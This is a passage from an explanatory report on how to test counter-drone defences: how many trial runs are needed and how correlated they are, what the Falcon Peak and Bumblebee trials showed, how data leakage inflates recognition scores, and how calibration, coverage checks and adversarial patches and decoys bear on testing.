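| Success rate to claim, at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 runs | 46 runs | 61 runs |
| 95% | 59 runs | 93 runs | 124 runs |
| 99% | 299 runs | 473 runs | 628 runs |

Good suppliers will often fail the shortest plan. A defence that truly stops 95% of attackers, comfortably better than the depot needs, has only a 23% chance of completing 29 runs without a failure. Its chance of passing rises to 41% under the plan that allows two failures in 61 runs. To reject good equipment less often, buyers have to pay for more flights.

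The testers must choose one plan and keep to it. Suppose they start with 29 runs, continue to 46 if one fails, and continue to 61 if a second fails. Each step looks legitimate in the table, but a defence with a true success rate of 90% now has three chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from about 5% to 9%.

Most real trials have some failures and no such plan, so analysts report a range instead. If a defence stops 18 drones in 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 68% to 99%, though its supplier will advertise 90%. A defence with a true rate of 68% would stop 18 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 99% would stop 18 or fewer about as rarely. The depot needs 90%, and the trial can't settle whether the defence lets through one drone in a hundred or nearly one in three. A rival that stopped 15 out of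 20 would have a range of about 51% to 91%, so the difference of three drones could easily be luck. Ten times as many runs, with 180 successes out of 200, would narrow the range to between 85% and 94%.

Testing the depot's limit on wrong engagements requires far more flights. The testers would need about 3,000 friendly flights without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the defence engages no more than 1 in 1,000 friendly drones. At 40 flights a day, that would take two and a half months.

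### Why 30 runs may be worth nine

These calculations all assume that the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect the chances of the next. But runs on the same day share the same wind, crew and radar settings. If the radar was badly aligned on Tuesday morning, every run that day suffers.

Survey statisticians have a correction for this. If each day has *m* runs, and *r* measures how strongly outcomes on the same day go together (0 for not at all, 1 for completely), then *n* runs carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

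*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If a trial has 30 runs, six a day for five days, and *r* is 0.5, the formula gives 30 / 3.5, or the equivalent of about nine independent runs. Thirty successes out of 30 would support a claimed success rate of only about 70%, compared with 90% if the runs were independent. Spread over ten days, the same 30 runs would count as 15. When every run succeeds, the trial provides no information about *r*, so the testers have to estimate it from earlier trials or cautiously count each day as a single run.

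Repeating the same trial adds little evidence about recognition software. Once engineers stop changing a model, it will generally give the same output for the same picture. If a quadcopter repeats a programmed path in the same light in front of the same trees, the camera sends the model nearly the same pictures every time. Fifty such runs may show that the interceptor's motors are reliable, but they are little better than one run at testing whether the model recognises that drone in that place. A trial with a different drone, background or season adds more evidence than another repetition.

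### Falcon Peak at Yuma

Public evidence from actual trials rarely allows such calculations. US Northern Command, which defends the United States, runs a series of counter-drone trials called Falcon Peak. The fourth, Falcon Peak 26.2, took place in September 2026 at Yuma Proving Ground in the Arizona desert, with separate lanes for interceptor drones, shotgun-based weapons and sensors. Vincent (2026) reports in *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* that at least 20 companies took part, with "anywhere between 15 and 30 opportunities to do intercepts".

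It is unclear whether each company had 15 to 30 opportunities or all the companies shared them. If each had that many, a company with 15 independent successes out of 15 could claim a success rate of at least 82%, and one with 30 out of 30 could claim at least 90%. If the companies shared them, most had one or two, which is enough to find an obvious fault but not to estimate a success rate.

The trials found faults. Vedomosti's *Часть противодроновых систем не сработала на испытаниях армии США в Аризоне*, which summarises Bloomberg's report on the trials, describes a couple of interceptors that only grazed their targets and another drone that could not take off in the heat. An interceptor from the company Harmattan AI hit its target without destroying it. The crew quickly launched a second, which brought the target down in less than two minutes.

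Testers have to choose a scoring method before the trial flights, because a result like Harmattan's can defensibly be scored in three ways. The success rate is one in two if they count interceptors and one in one if they count targets. If they score by time, the result depends on the target's speed. In two minutes, a slow quadcopter at 15 metres per second covers up to 1.8 kilometres, while the depot's fastest attacker would cover 15.6 kilometres.

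For the exercise, Northern Command's test team supplied the command software, Anduril's Lattice, and every company had to feed its sensor readings and tracks into it. The testers could therefore record everyone's data in one place. But Lattice shows only what the sensors reported, so the testers need another source for each target's true position.

A good result in the desert at Yuma should not make anyone confident that a defence will work in a city. Northern Command chose the site because it resembles much of the border with Mexico, and the targets represented the kind of small drones that drug cartels fly. Vincent (2026), in *Northcom’s next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area*, reports that Brigadier General Jason Rueschhoff, the command's director of operations, pointed out that buildings and radars cause little interference there. The next Falcon Peak will move to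 a city, where Rueschhoff expects new problems, above all the risk of harm to people and property.

### Bumblebee from April to September

Equipment can change while an army is testing it, as the Bumblebee did. The American company Perennial Autonomy makes this quadcopter, which intercepts other drones by ramming them. With the first version, V1, a soldier steers all the way to impact. With V2, the soldier chooses the target and presses a button, then image recognition locks on and software flies the final approach.

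On 23 April 2026 the task force began assessing V2 prototypes at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. SIGNAL Magazine's *Initial Counter-Drone Technologies Deliver a Sting* (2026) describes soldiers with very little counter-drone training flying both the V2 and the older V1 at distances of up to 900 metres against a target drone called the "rabbit", while company staff watched. Novices took part because the task force wants equipment that needs little training. Reporters who came to see the V2 mostly saw the V1. In both of the demonstrations they watched, soldiers piloted two V1s chasing a third, also piloted by a soldier, that played the enemy, according to CBS News' *82nd Airborne soldiers train on drone-countering maneuvers used in Ukraine*. Those two flights could show how well soldiers steer, but they did not test the recognition software.

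Engineers then worked beside experienced Army operators to improve V2. By the next public assessment, at Fort Benning in Georgia from 6 to 10 July, the task force had evaluated it for nine weeks in total. This time the operators came from the 75th Ranger Regiment and knew their drones well. Roaten reports in *Pentagon's C-UAS organization testing new red-air UAS* that the evaluators flew two quadcopters, a commercial DJI Matrice and one from the American firm Dracoe, along pre-programmed paths. A task force official told her that more varied targets would give better results.

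Janes' *Special Report* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of the failures in the July flights. Its reporter watched the interceptor's video and saw V2 lock on to a target at low altitude and then lose it. An operator explained that the software has trouble picking out a drone against trees and does better against blue sky. A few times, the interceptor flew close to its target and missed before hitting it on a later attempt. Sergeant Major Kellen Rowley of the task force saw "marked improvement" but said the technology was "definitely not there yet".

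Rowley had a sound reason for using experienced pilots. They removed one variable, so the evaluators could see how well the software performed. But he also thinks the interceptor's main merit is that a novice can fly it, and he wanted novices for the next assessment. Evaluators need both groups to test both the software and novices' ability to fly the interceptor, because a novice's miss may be the fault of either the pilot or the software, while an expert may score a hit by placing the interceptor so well that the software has little left to do.

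At Yuma in September, a Bumblebee interceptor only grazed its target. The company adjusted the software, and the interceptor destroyed the target on its next run. Quick repairs are useful in a war where the enemy changes drones every few months, but this result is very weak evidence of reliability. The earlier runs tested software that the company has since replaced, so the new version has one success in one run in this episode. That supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that its success rate is at least 5%. The repair may also have introduced a new fault, and only repeating the earlier scenarios would reveal it. For a scored trial, the supplier has to stop changing the software before the first run, and the testers have to restart the count after any change.

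The manufacturer claims a direct-hit rate above 70%, according to *Pentagon sınır güvenliğinde doktrin mi değiştiriyor?* in the newspaper Ekonomim. The article does not give the number of attempts, and as few as nine independent attempts, all of them hits, would be enough to support the claim. It also reports a three-year agreement, made in May, under which the Pentagon can buy up to $500 million worth of the company's drones, including Bumblebees. The agreement does not oblige the Pentagon to spend the money, but the Pentagon agreed to the terms two months before its own evaluators said the technology was not ready.

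### How demonstrations mislead

An honest demonstration can still make a defence look better than it is, because companies often know the targets in advance. For its counter-drone trials, Canada has each company submit a test plan. The Government of Canada's *Counter Unmanned Aerial Systems (CUAS) 2024 Test Plan Template* includes a section where the company requests the types and numbers of targets to be flown by the red team, the testers who play the enemy. In the template for the next urban event, the Government of Canada's *Counter Uncrewed Aerial Systems (CUAS) 2027 (Urban) Test Plan Template*, the company also proposes a daily schedule and evaluation criteria. This makes good use of range time for a company that is still developing its product, but a buyer who reads the results later should take into account that the company helped shape the test.

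Weather and background matter as much as the target. Clear air and a plain sky help cameras, and V2's trouble with trees at Fort Benning would not have appeared if all the targets had flown high. The Pentagon has planned a laser trial at Dugway in Utah, due by mid-December 2026, with targets both above and below the horizon, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Picks Seven Laser Teams for Dugway Drone Shoot-Off* (2026). Testing at both heights is sensible because the head of the task force wants successful systems to receive purchase orders immediately. Harsh weather can also expose faults that a mild day would hide, as when a drone at Yuma could not take off in the heat.

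In trials, company staff often operate the equipment or stand beside the people who do. They know which warnings to ignore and how to restart a frozen screen. A crew at the front may have had a week's training and little sleep. The difference in performance is worth measuring, and testers can do this by giving both crews the same set of attacks.

Discarding failed runs may do the most damage, because nobody can see it in the published result. Suppose a defence stops 14 drones in 20 runs, a rate of 70% with a range of about 46% to 88%, and so fails the depot's requirement of 90%. If the supplier then persuades the testers to remove four of the six failures as "technical faults", the score becomes 14 out of 16, or 88%, and the new range of about 62% to 98% includes the required figure. A case like the drone that stayed on the ground at Yuma would provoke this argument, but it counts as a failure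 if the requirement covers desert heat.

Armies sometimes publish too little about a trial for the public to judge the results. In November 2026, American soldiers in Poland spent five days testing the FD-1, an interceptor that a pilot steers by video, but the Army did not release the number of drones used or targets hit, according to El Cronista's *Instead of firing pricey missiles at cheap drones*. In an official announcement about a trial at Yuma earlier that year, *JIATF 401 Validates Next-Generation Counter-Drone Technology at Yuma*, Scher (2026) wrote that the Sky Valor system had "demonstrated its ability" to detect and defeat threats. That statement would be true after one interception or 299. Armies have good reasons to hide weaknesses from an enemy, but they could let independent reviewers with security clearance see the full log.

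### Targets that fly like autonomous weapons

A target drone behaves differently when a person is flying it. A pilot who sees an interceptor coming can dodge, although range safety rules may forbid sharp turns. A pilot who loses the video link may give up, whereas an autonomous weapon can continue without one. The weapon may also turn suddenly when its software finds a target, at a moment nobody on either side chose. Trials against piloted drones can therefore overstate how well a defence would work against autonomous weapons. They can also understate it, because a skilled pilot may be harder to catch than simple software.

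Target drones on programmed paths, such as those at Fort Benning, need no pilot, but they fly from point to point without searching for anything or making any decisions. An earlier Falcon Peak exercise came somewhat closer to the real threat. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Northern Command ran hundreds of incursions over several days, some with several drones at once and some with drones that navigate without emitting a signal. The defences succeeded against some and failed against others. As with fibre-optic drones, however, the absence of a signal alone does not test a defence against a weapon that chooses what to attack.

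To test that, the red team needs a target with its own camera and recognition software, an inert payload, and several mock fuel tanks or vehicles to choose from. Neither the crew nor the testers would know which one it would attack, so the defence could not rely on a predictable path. The range would still need a way to stop the target if it strayed. A receive-only radio that cuts the motors on command would work, because the defence could detect the target from its signal if it carried a transmitter.

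## Testing the recognition software on unfamiliar drones and conditions

A live trial gives the recognition software only a few dozen attackers to classify, but recordings can supply thousands. Testers gather camera footage, radar returns, sounds or radio signals from earlier flights, label each recording's contents, and compare the software's output with the labels. They can rerun the test on every new version at almost no cost. The test covers only classification, which is one step of the chain. Its score can also be far too high if the test recordings resemble the training recordings.

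### What the scores mean

Recall is the share of the drones present that the software finds, and precision is the share of its reported drones that are drones. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, measured both for seven versions of YOLO, a widely used family of image detectors, on thermal video. One version had a precision of 97% but a recall of 46%, so it missed more than half of the drones. Another had a recall of 58% but a precision of only 63%. Researchers often combine the two measures into average precision, which summarises precision across all possible confidence thresholds and runs from 0 to 1.

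These figures are based on individual video frames. At 25 frames a second, a drone that crosses the picture in four seconds appears in 100 frames, and detecting it in 46 of them may be enough to hold a track. But a recall of 46% could also mean that the software follows some drones throughout and never detects others. Testers should also report the share of flights in which the software detected the drone in time.

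Precision depends on how many harmless objects the test includes, as with the birds at the depot. Some public test sets include none. *DroneShield-AI* (Bayizere, 2026) scored a camera model at 0.88 average precision on 2,200 drone pictures. Every picture contained a drone, so the test could not measure how often the model would raise an alarm at an empty sky.

A single score also hides the effect of distance. Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026), in *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation*, tested software that recognises drones by their sound. They set its threshold so that 1% of one-second stretches of background noise caused a false alarm, which comes to about 36 an hour. On one set of flights it detected 88% of the seconds in which a drone was flying, but only because most of those recordings came from within 100 metres:

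| Distance to the microphone | Detected from 1 second of sound | Detected from 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 m | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| 50–100 m | 80.5% | 85.5% |
| 100–150 m | 52.2% | 67.5% |
| 150–200 m | 2.6% | 12.8% |

Listening for longer improves recognition of distant drones but delays the result. The depot's fastest attacker would cover 150 metres in just over a second, although a large, fast drone may be louder than the small ones in this test.

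For cameras, the useful measure is the target's size in the picture. The thermal detector with 46% recall missed 71% of the smallest targets, which covered less than 8 by 8 pixels, and 34% of those between 16 and 32 pixels across, but 69% of the next size up. A drone could therefore become harder to detect as it came closer. Lenhard and colleagues think the detector probably missed so many of these larger targets because they made up no more than 1% of the labelled drones. The test set had no targets larger than these, so nobody knows how the detector would handle a drone that fills much of the picture.

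### Why one flight must not appear in both sets

Engineers divide their recordings into a training set that the model learns from, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final score. If they randomly assign individual frames to these sets, nearly identical frames from the same second of the same flight end up in both the training and test sets. The model can then score well by matching a test frame to a flight it trained on, which it can't do with a new flight in service.

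Radio recordings have the same problem. Each one contains the drone's signal along with traces of the local Wi-Fi and of the path the signal took. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, measured the effect on DroneRF, a public dataset with four independent recordings of each of two drone models. When he shuffled short segments across the training and test sets, the software told the two models apart with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.74. When he held out whole recordings for testing, the score fell to 0.46, about what guessing would achieve.

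Shulman also built artificial data in which even a perfect classifier could be right only about 65% of the time. When each recording carried strong traces of its own, accuracy was 100% on the shuffled test and about 50% on new recordings. A linear classifier, which weights each measured feature and adds up the results, can almost always separate *N* labelled points if it has at least *N* features to work with. DroneRF has eight recordings of the two drones, and Shulman's analysis assumes about 20 features, so a model can learn to recognise each recording and look up its label. He recommends treating any claim to identify drone types as unsupported when there are so few recordings.

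Four recordings per drone are also too few to measure the true score precisely. Shulman gives a 95% range of 0.44 to 0.47, but he treated segments of the same recording as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The dataset, DroneRF, has only one recording without a drone, so no split can test whether software distinguishes drones from a new background. Bayizere's F1 of 0.99 for detecting drones in DroneRF therefore does not show that the software can do this.

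Other kinds of image data show similar problems. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) reports an exploratory comparison of two splits of thermal pictures of people on the ground. Recall was 33% on the published split and 12% when whole blocks of related pictures were held out. Testers can also look for leakage directly. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) reduces each photograph of discarded computer hardware to a 64-bit code and treats pictures whose codes differ by only a few bits as near-duplicates. After a random split, 75% of the test pictures had a near-duplicate in the training set. The same check would work on drone pictures.

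Separating the recordings does not remove every shortcut. In one sound dataset that Bayizere used, the drone sounds came from drone recordings and the other sounds from unrelated collections. His model reached 98% accuracy, but a program using only four simple statistics reached 93%. Both could have recognised differences between the collections instead of the sound of a drone. Testers should record drones and harmless sounds with the same microphones at the same sites, and compare the model with a simple program.

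### Holding out drone types, sites and seasons

A test can still be too easy when the data are split by flight. *A2A-UAV* (2026), a camera and radar dataset, assigns each of its 109 recording groups to either the training, validation or test set, which keeps neighbouring frames together. But all 15 drone types appear in all three sets, so the score measures how well a model recognises new flights of familiar drones, while an enemy may send a drone that nobody has recorded.

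To test whether the software can recognise an unfamiliar drone type, engineers must remove every recording of that type from training and validation and use those recordings only in the test. They can do the same with a site or a season, since leaves, snow and insects all change what sensors pick up. If they have recordings from five sites, they can train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each site once. The lowest of the five scores deserves as much attention as the average. Engineers should also hold out a drone type, a site and a season together, because in a real attack all three may be unfamiliar.

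A buyer often can't check any of this, because the supplier owns the training data. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) notes that the Pentagon may have no access to such data. In *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, Freeman and Wach (2023) hypothesise that testers with access to the model and its training data would need fewer tests. Without access, the buyer's safest course is to make new recordings after the supplier has stopped changing the software, and never to give them to the supplier.

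### How far the scores fall

A detector's score depends on the dataset as well as the model. According to the survey *Securing the Skies* (2025), one detector design reached an average precision of 0.97 on one collection of drone videos and 0.50 on another. Lenhard and colleagues studied such differences by training the same detector separately on each of three thermal collections and testing each version on all three. CST covers several seasons, day and night. Hamburg2 uses footage from a harbour for training and from a university campus for testing. LRDDv3 consists of false-colour video filmed from another drone. The table gives average precision, counting a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least 25%.

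| Training data | Tested on CST | Tested on Hamburg2 | Tested on LRDDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CST | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.010 |
| Hamburg2 | 0.291 | 0.685 | 0.002 |
| LRDDv3 | 0.426 | 0.746 | 0.418 |

The detector trained on CST did well on Hamburg2, even better than the one trained on Hamburg2, but it failed almost completely on LRDDv3. False colour may explain much of that failure, but the viewing angle and scenery also differed, and the researchers could not separate the causes. More training pictures did not always produce a better result, as the detector trained on LRDDv3 did better on CST than the one trained on Hamburg2, which has more than twice as many pictures.

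Hamburg2 also allows a narrower comparison, because two thermal cameras filmed the same flights. On test pictures from the InfraTec camera, a detector trained on that camera scored 0.690, while one trained on the FLIR camera scored 0.459. On FLIR pictures, the InfraTec-trained detector did almost as well as the FLIR-trained one (0.614 against 0.625). The cameras differed in resolution and field of view as well as electronics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sensor. The results are still a good reason to repeat the test if an army replaces a camera, even when the new one has better specifications.

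The sound detector held up better. With its threshold fixed, it detected 92% of the seconds of drone sound in new recordings from familiar equipment, and an average of 78% in five outside collections with other microphones and sites. Reuter and colleagues raised that average to 83% by altering the training sounds, for example by imitating different microphones. The detector then caught over 98% in two of the collections, but only 66% in the hardest. Some drone models may have appeared in both the training data and the outside collections, so the detector could do worse on entirely new models.

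False alarms stayed near the intended 1% on street traffic but rose to 2.5% on a varied collection of everyday sounds. A few of those sounds caused far more false alarms than the rest, with the software reporting a drone in 17% of the washing-machine segments, 16% of the chainsaw segments and 14% of the insect segments. A site that tested the software only in winter might therefore underestimate its false alarms in summer, when insects are more active.

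### Classifying intent and swarms

Some software also tries to infer from a drone's flight path whether it is scouting or attacking, or whether several drones are acting together. Bayizere trained one classifier for each of these tasks on simulated flights. Under familiar simulated conditions, the intent classifier was right 95% of the time and the swarm classifier 98.5%. He then changed the conditions, for example by adding noise to the measurements. When he combined several changes, the accuracy of both classifiers fell to 60–62%, compared with 25% for guessing.

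One of Bayizere's earlier measurements suggests how such a drop can arise. When the layout of the protected site changed, the intent classifier's accuracy fell to 0.69 with inputs tied to that layout, compared with 0.90 with inputs that did not depend on the site's scale. The layout-based inputs had apparently led the model to learn the site along with the behaviour.

The exact numbers deserve little weight. Bayizere, who works alone, wrote the hostile flight patterns himself because no public recordings of real hostile swarms exist, and he trained each classifier only once. The patterns were also easy to tell apart. A program using eight summary statistics scored 90% on intent under familiar conditions, and one using eleven scored 99.5%, higher than the swarm classifier. Real attackers may vary their flying or imitate civilian aircraft, which could cause a larger drop in accuracy. The results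 are a good reason to test such classifiers under several changes at once, but they can't be used to predict accuracy in war.

### Whether 90% confidence means 90%

A recognition model usually gives a confidence with each label. The model is calibrated if, for example, labels with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The firing rule in the depot example needs a real probability. If a model gives 95% confidence to objects that turn out to be drones only 70% of the time, a commander who fires whenever confidence is above 90% will fire at the wrong objects far more often than intended.

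Testers check this by grouping detections of similar confidence and comparing each group's stated confidence with the share that was right. Suppose that a model produces 600 detections at 95% confidence, of which 570 are right, and 400 at 60%, of which 160 are right. The first group is exactly calibrated. In the second, only 40% are right, a gap of 20 points. Weighting each gap by the group's share of all detections gives the expected calibration error:

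0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08

Engineers can often reduce the error with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant, chosen using validation data, before turning them into probabilities. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) sets out a test that measures calibration before and after this correction, and whether the least certain detections are most often wrong. The second measurement is needed because a model that gives every object 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated but does not help the crew decide which alarms to check.

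A detector that is well calibrated on a benchmark may not be well calibrated at a real site. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) reports an infrared detector that was overconfident when its confidence was around 55% but well calibrated when its confidence was near the maximum. It also warns that when most test frames contain a drone, a model that confidently reports drones will look well calibrated regardless of how good it is.

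Calibration also depends on how common drones are. At the depot, where harmless tracks far outnumber drones, a model calibrated on equal numbers of drones and birds could give 90% confidence to a track that has only about a 2% chance of being a drone. Engineers need to adjust the confidence for the traffic expected at each site and check it on recordings made there.

### Finding the untested conditions

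A test set of 100,000 pictures can include none taken in fog. To find such gaps, testers divide the possible combinations of drone type and operating conditions into cells. If the depot's owners distinguish six kinds of drone, five backgrounds, four kinds of weather, three seasons, and day from night, there are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 720 cells. The testers count the independent flights in each cell, because a thousand frames from one flight are not a thousand independent tests. They should report a cell with no flights as untested instead of estimating its score from similar cells.

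Flying 29 times in every cell, the minimum for a 90% claim, would take 20,880 flights. As in live trials, testers can instead cover every pair of settings at least once. This takes at least 30 flights, because there are 30 combinations of drone and background, but it can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers of AI for aircraft to show that their data are both complete and representative. Complete data include the necessary combinations of conditions, and representative data include each condition in the expected proportion. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure the second property with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each condition, *P* is the expected share and *Q* the share in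 the data:

*D* = sum of *P* × ln(*P*/*Q*)

If half of all attacks are expected at night but only 10% of the test flights take place then, *D* is 0.51. If 30% of the test flights are at night, *D* falls to 0.09. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating values of 0.50 or more as a failure and values from 0.05 to 0.15 as good, but these are rules of thumb, and EASA sets no such limits.

This measure can give a good score even when the test set is missing a combination of conditions. Suppose fog is expected in 1% of flights but the test set has none. The formula would divide by zero, so the method replaces the missing share with one in a million. *D* is then 0.08, which counts as good. The method therefore needs its second step, a separate check for missing combinations. An enemy who learned that the software fails in fog could also wait for fog before attacking, and the expected 1% would no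 longer apply.

Researchers sometimes exclude hard cases from their data. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) leaves out medium- and long-range signals because some were too weak to train on. *μDopplerTag* (2026) uses the small radar frequency shifts that turning propellers cause, which help to distinguish drones from birds. It restricts its flights to the area that the radar's antennas covered. Both choices are reasonable for studying a new method, but a test of a defence should report the excluded cases as either failures or untested.

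Even where every cell has data, an average can hide a bad one. The table gives results by background for the thermal detector with 46% recall:

| Background | Test frames | Drones missed | Reported drones that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 4,803 | 12% | 1% |
| Sky | 6,611 | 22% | 3% |
| Mountains | 10,687 | 51% | 2% |
| Jungle | 13,651 | 58% | 1% |
| Buildings | 8,458 | 64% | 11% |
| Urban areas | 26,004 | 68% | 2% |
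| All | 70,214 | 54% | 3% |

A supplier could truthfully report a miss rate anywhere from 12% to 68% for the same software by choosing the backgrounds. Building backgrounds made up 43% of the training frames, so adding more such footage may not fix the weakness. The cell figures are uncertain because the 70,214 frames come from only 60 video sequences, an average of ten per background.

A requirement should therefore set a minimum score for each important cell as well as for the whole. In *Assuring trustworthy computer vision for rapid counter-drone system testing and deployment*, Anaudov, Chua and colleagues propose something similar for military computer vision models, with reference datasets that include hard-to-detect targets and clear go/no-go criteria. For the depot, a poor score on drones seen against buildings might be tolerable if no buildings stand nearby, but a poor score against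 trees would not be.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

No test set will contain every drone an enemy might build. An ordinary classifier has to give each object one of the labels it learned, so it may label a new drone as a bird with high confidence. Engineers can add a separate check that flags inputs unlike anything in the training data.

*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (Liu, Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes software that detects unfamiliar drones from their radio signals. The software turns each signal into a list of numbers and calculates the average list for each known drone type. It then measures how far a new signal lies from each average, allowing for how much signals of that type normally vary. If the distance to the nearest type exceeds that type's limit, the software reports an unknown drone. The limit is the average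 distance of the type's own signals plus three standard deviations. This would accept at least 99.7% of familiar signals if the distances followed a normal distribution, an assumption testers should check on new recordings.

To test the flag, Liu and colleagues trained the software on 18 drone types and kept six others as unknowns. They report that it did not mistake the unknown types for known ones. Such a test has to measure both how often the software misses unknown drones and how often it flags known ones, because a flag that marks everything as unknown would also catch every new drone. *A Federated Learning-based Lightweight Network with Zero Trust for UAV Authentication* (2025) summarises performance on unknown drones with a common measure, the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown drone gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen known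 one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Testers still need the two error rates at the score limit the crew will use. If the software flags 1% of familiar tracks, the depot's 1,000 harmless tracks a day will produce ten flags.

The result depends on which unknown types are chosen, because a drone quite unlike the known ones is easier to flag than a slightly modified version of a known model. Engineers should set the limit with one group of held-out types and test it with another, since a type that helped to set the limit is no longer unknown. They should also include familiar drones at long range and in bad weather, to check whether the software flags new drones or just weak signals.

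A flag shows only that an object is unfamiliar, and a new civilian drone may be as unfamiliar as a new weapon. The crew needs a procedure for checking flagged objects with another sensor, and testers should time it. A flag based on radio can't help against an autonomous weapon that transmits nothing, so the camera, radar and sound models each need their own flag, tested on drone types left out of that model's training data.

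## Testing against an enemy who tries to deceive the defence

Test recordings that match the expected weather, backgrounds and drone types show how well a defence works when the enemy has not chosen the conditions to defeat it. An enemy will send more of whatever the defence handles worst, so testers have to find those weaknesses first, and random sampling is a poor way to find them. If one attack in a hundred uses a certain disguise, there is a 74% chance that 30 randomly chosen test flights won't include it (0.99³⁰).

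### Why the average depends on the enemy

Suppose the depot's defence stops 95% of plain drones but only 40% of drones with a certain disguise. If *d* is the share of attackers that use it, the overall success rate is:

0.95 × (1 − *d*) + 0.40 × *d*

| Share of attackers disguised | Attackers stopped |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 5% | 92% |
| 10% | 89.5% |
| 50% | 67.5% |
| 100% | 40% |

The defence meets the depot's 90% requirement only if no more than about 9% of attackers are disguised. A supplier who disguises one test drone in 20 can therefore expect to pass, and the depot's owners can't prove that this mix is wrong, because the real mix depends on what the enemy decides later. The test report therefore has to give the 40% success rate against disguised drones separately.

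Disguises have drawbacks that limit how far an enemy will use them. They may add weight, slow the drone down or take time to build. Of every 100 plain drones sent, 5 get through, compared with 60 of every 100 disguised ones, so an enemy who cares only about how many drones get through per dollar would pay up to 12 times as much for a disguised drone as for a plain one. Testers should estimate a disguise's drawbacks, including its cost, as well as how well it works.

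### Altered appearance

An attacker can change a drone's colour, covering or shape so that the recognition software misses it. To test the software against this, engineers fly the same drone with and without the changes, on the same path and in the same light, and compare how often and at what distance the software recognises it. They also need to fly it with a randomly patterned covering, to find out whether the specific design matters or any covering would have the same effect.

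Much of the research concerns adversarial patches, which are printed patterns computer-designed to lower a recognition model's score. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, studied patches for civilian cars seen from above. They first pasted the patches into digital pictures. Without a patch, the detector's average precision was 56%.

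| Position of the pattern | Random pattern | Designed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20% | 6% |
| Around three sides of the car | 27% | 7% |
| Along two sides | 40% | 11% |

In Woo and Lee's figures for the roof, a random pattern already accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. This suggests that most of the loss came from covering much of the roof with anything, although Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the designed patterns.

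The choice of measure also changes which attack looks most effective. Patterns around the car reduced the detector's confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for patterns on the roof, but the roof patterns reduced average precision slightly more. Adding simulated weather while designing the patterns made them less effective as measured by confidence but more effective as measured by average precision. Testers should therefore measure whether the defence finds the object.

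The ranking of the patches changed again outdoors. The results in Woo and Lee's table for printed patches come from a 2022 experiment by Du and colleagues, who filmed cars from a building about 40 metres high and from a drone at about 60 metres. On a side street, patches on the roof cut the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. Patches around the car, which had done best by this measure in computer tests, left it at 43% in one case and 75% in another. Woo and Lee's explanation is that a roof patch moves with the car, while the effect of patches on the ground depends on their exact position and the viewing angle.

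The software misses a car only when its confidence falls below the threshold for reporting one. If the normal score is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.4, a fall to 34% of normal leaves 0.31 and the software misses the car, but a fall to 75% leaves 0.68 and it still reports the car. In the car park, confidence with the roof patches ranged from 21% to 75% of normal. The 7,351 frames from the two places show only three cars, so they are weak evidence of how the patches would work on others.

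A counter-drone camera, by contrast, usually looks up at a small aircraft. If the drone covers less than 8 by 8 pixels, like the smallest targets in the thermal tests above, the camera cannot make out a detailed pattern on it. The pattern could matter more to an interceptor's own camera in the last seconds, when the target is large in the picture, so a test of altered appearance should include that final approach.

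Engineers can respond with adversarial training, which adds pictures of attacks to the training data, or with software that finds and masks suspicious patches. Woo and Lee also suggest checking whether an object's score changes oddly from frame to frame. According to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, defences trained on known attacks are ineffective against new ones, and making a model more robust often lowers its ordinary performance.

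### Decoys and imitation

A decoy is a harmless object built to look like a threat. Testers vary its size, heat, radar echo and movement, and fly it both alone and among real attackers. They count how many decoys the defence engages, how many real drones it misses meanwhile, and how long it takes to tell the two apart. Decoys can also use up a defender's ammunition. The usual way to identify decoys is to add a second sensor that measures something they don't copy, but checking it takes time the defence may not have.

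An attacker can also make a drone imitate something harmless, such as a bird. To test this, testers vary the drone's speed, height and flight path, and measure how often the defence mistakes it for a bird. The same test has to include real birds, because if engineers lower the alarm threshold to catch the imitation, the extra false alarms are also an effect of the attack.

A drone that imitates a civilian flight exploits weaknesses in identification more than in classification. The defence may correctly recognise it as a drone but mistake it for a delivery flight because it follows an approved route or transmits a plausible identity code. Testers vary the route, the timing and the validity of the code, and count both the attackers that pass as civilian and the genuine civilian flights that the defence then treats as hostile. The claimed protections are codes that outsiders can't forge and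 checks against filed flight plans. Testers should test each protection without the other, since an enemy may be able to block the data link that carries the flight plans.

### Jamming and false signals

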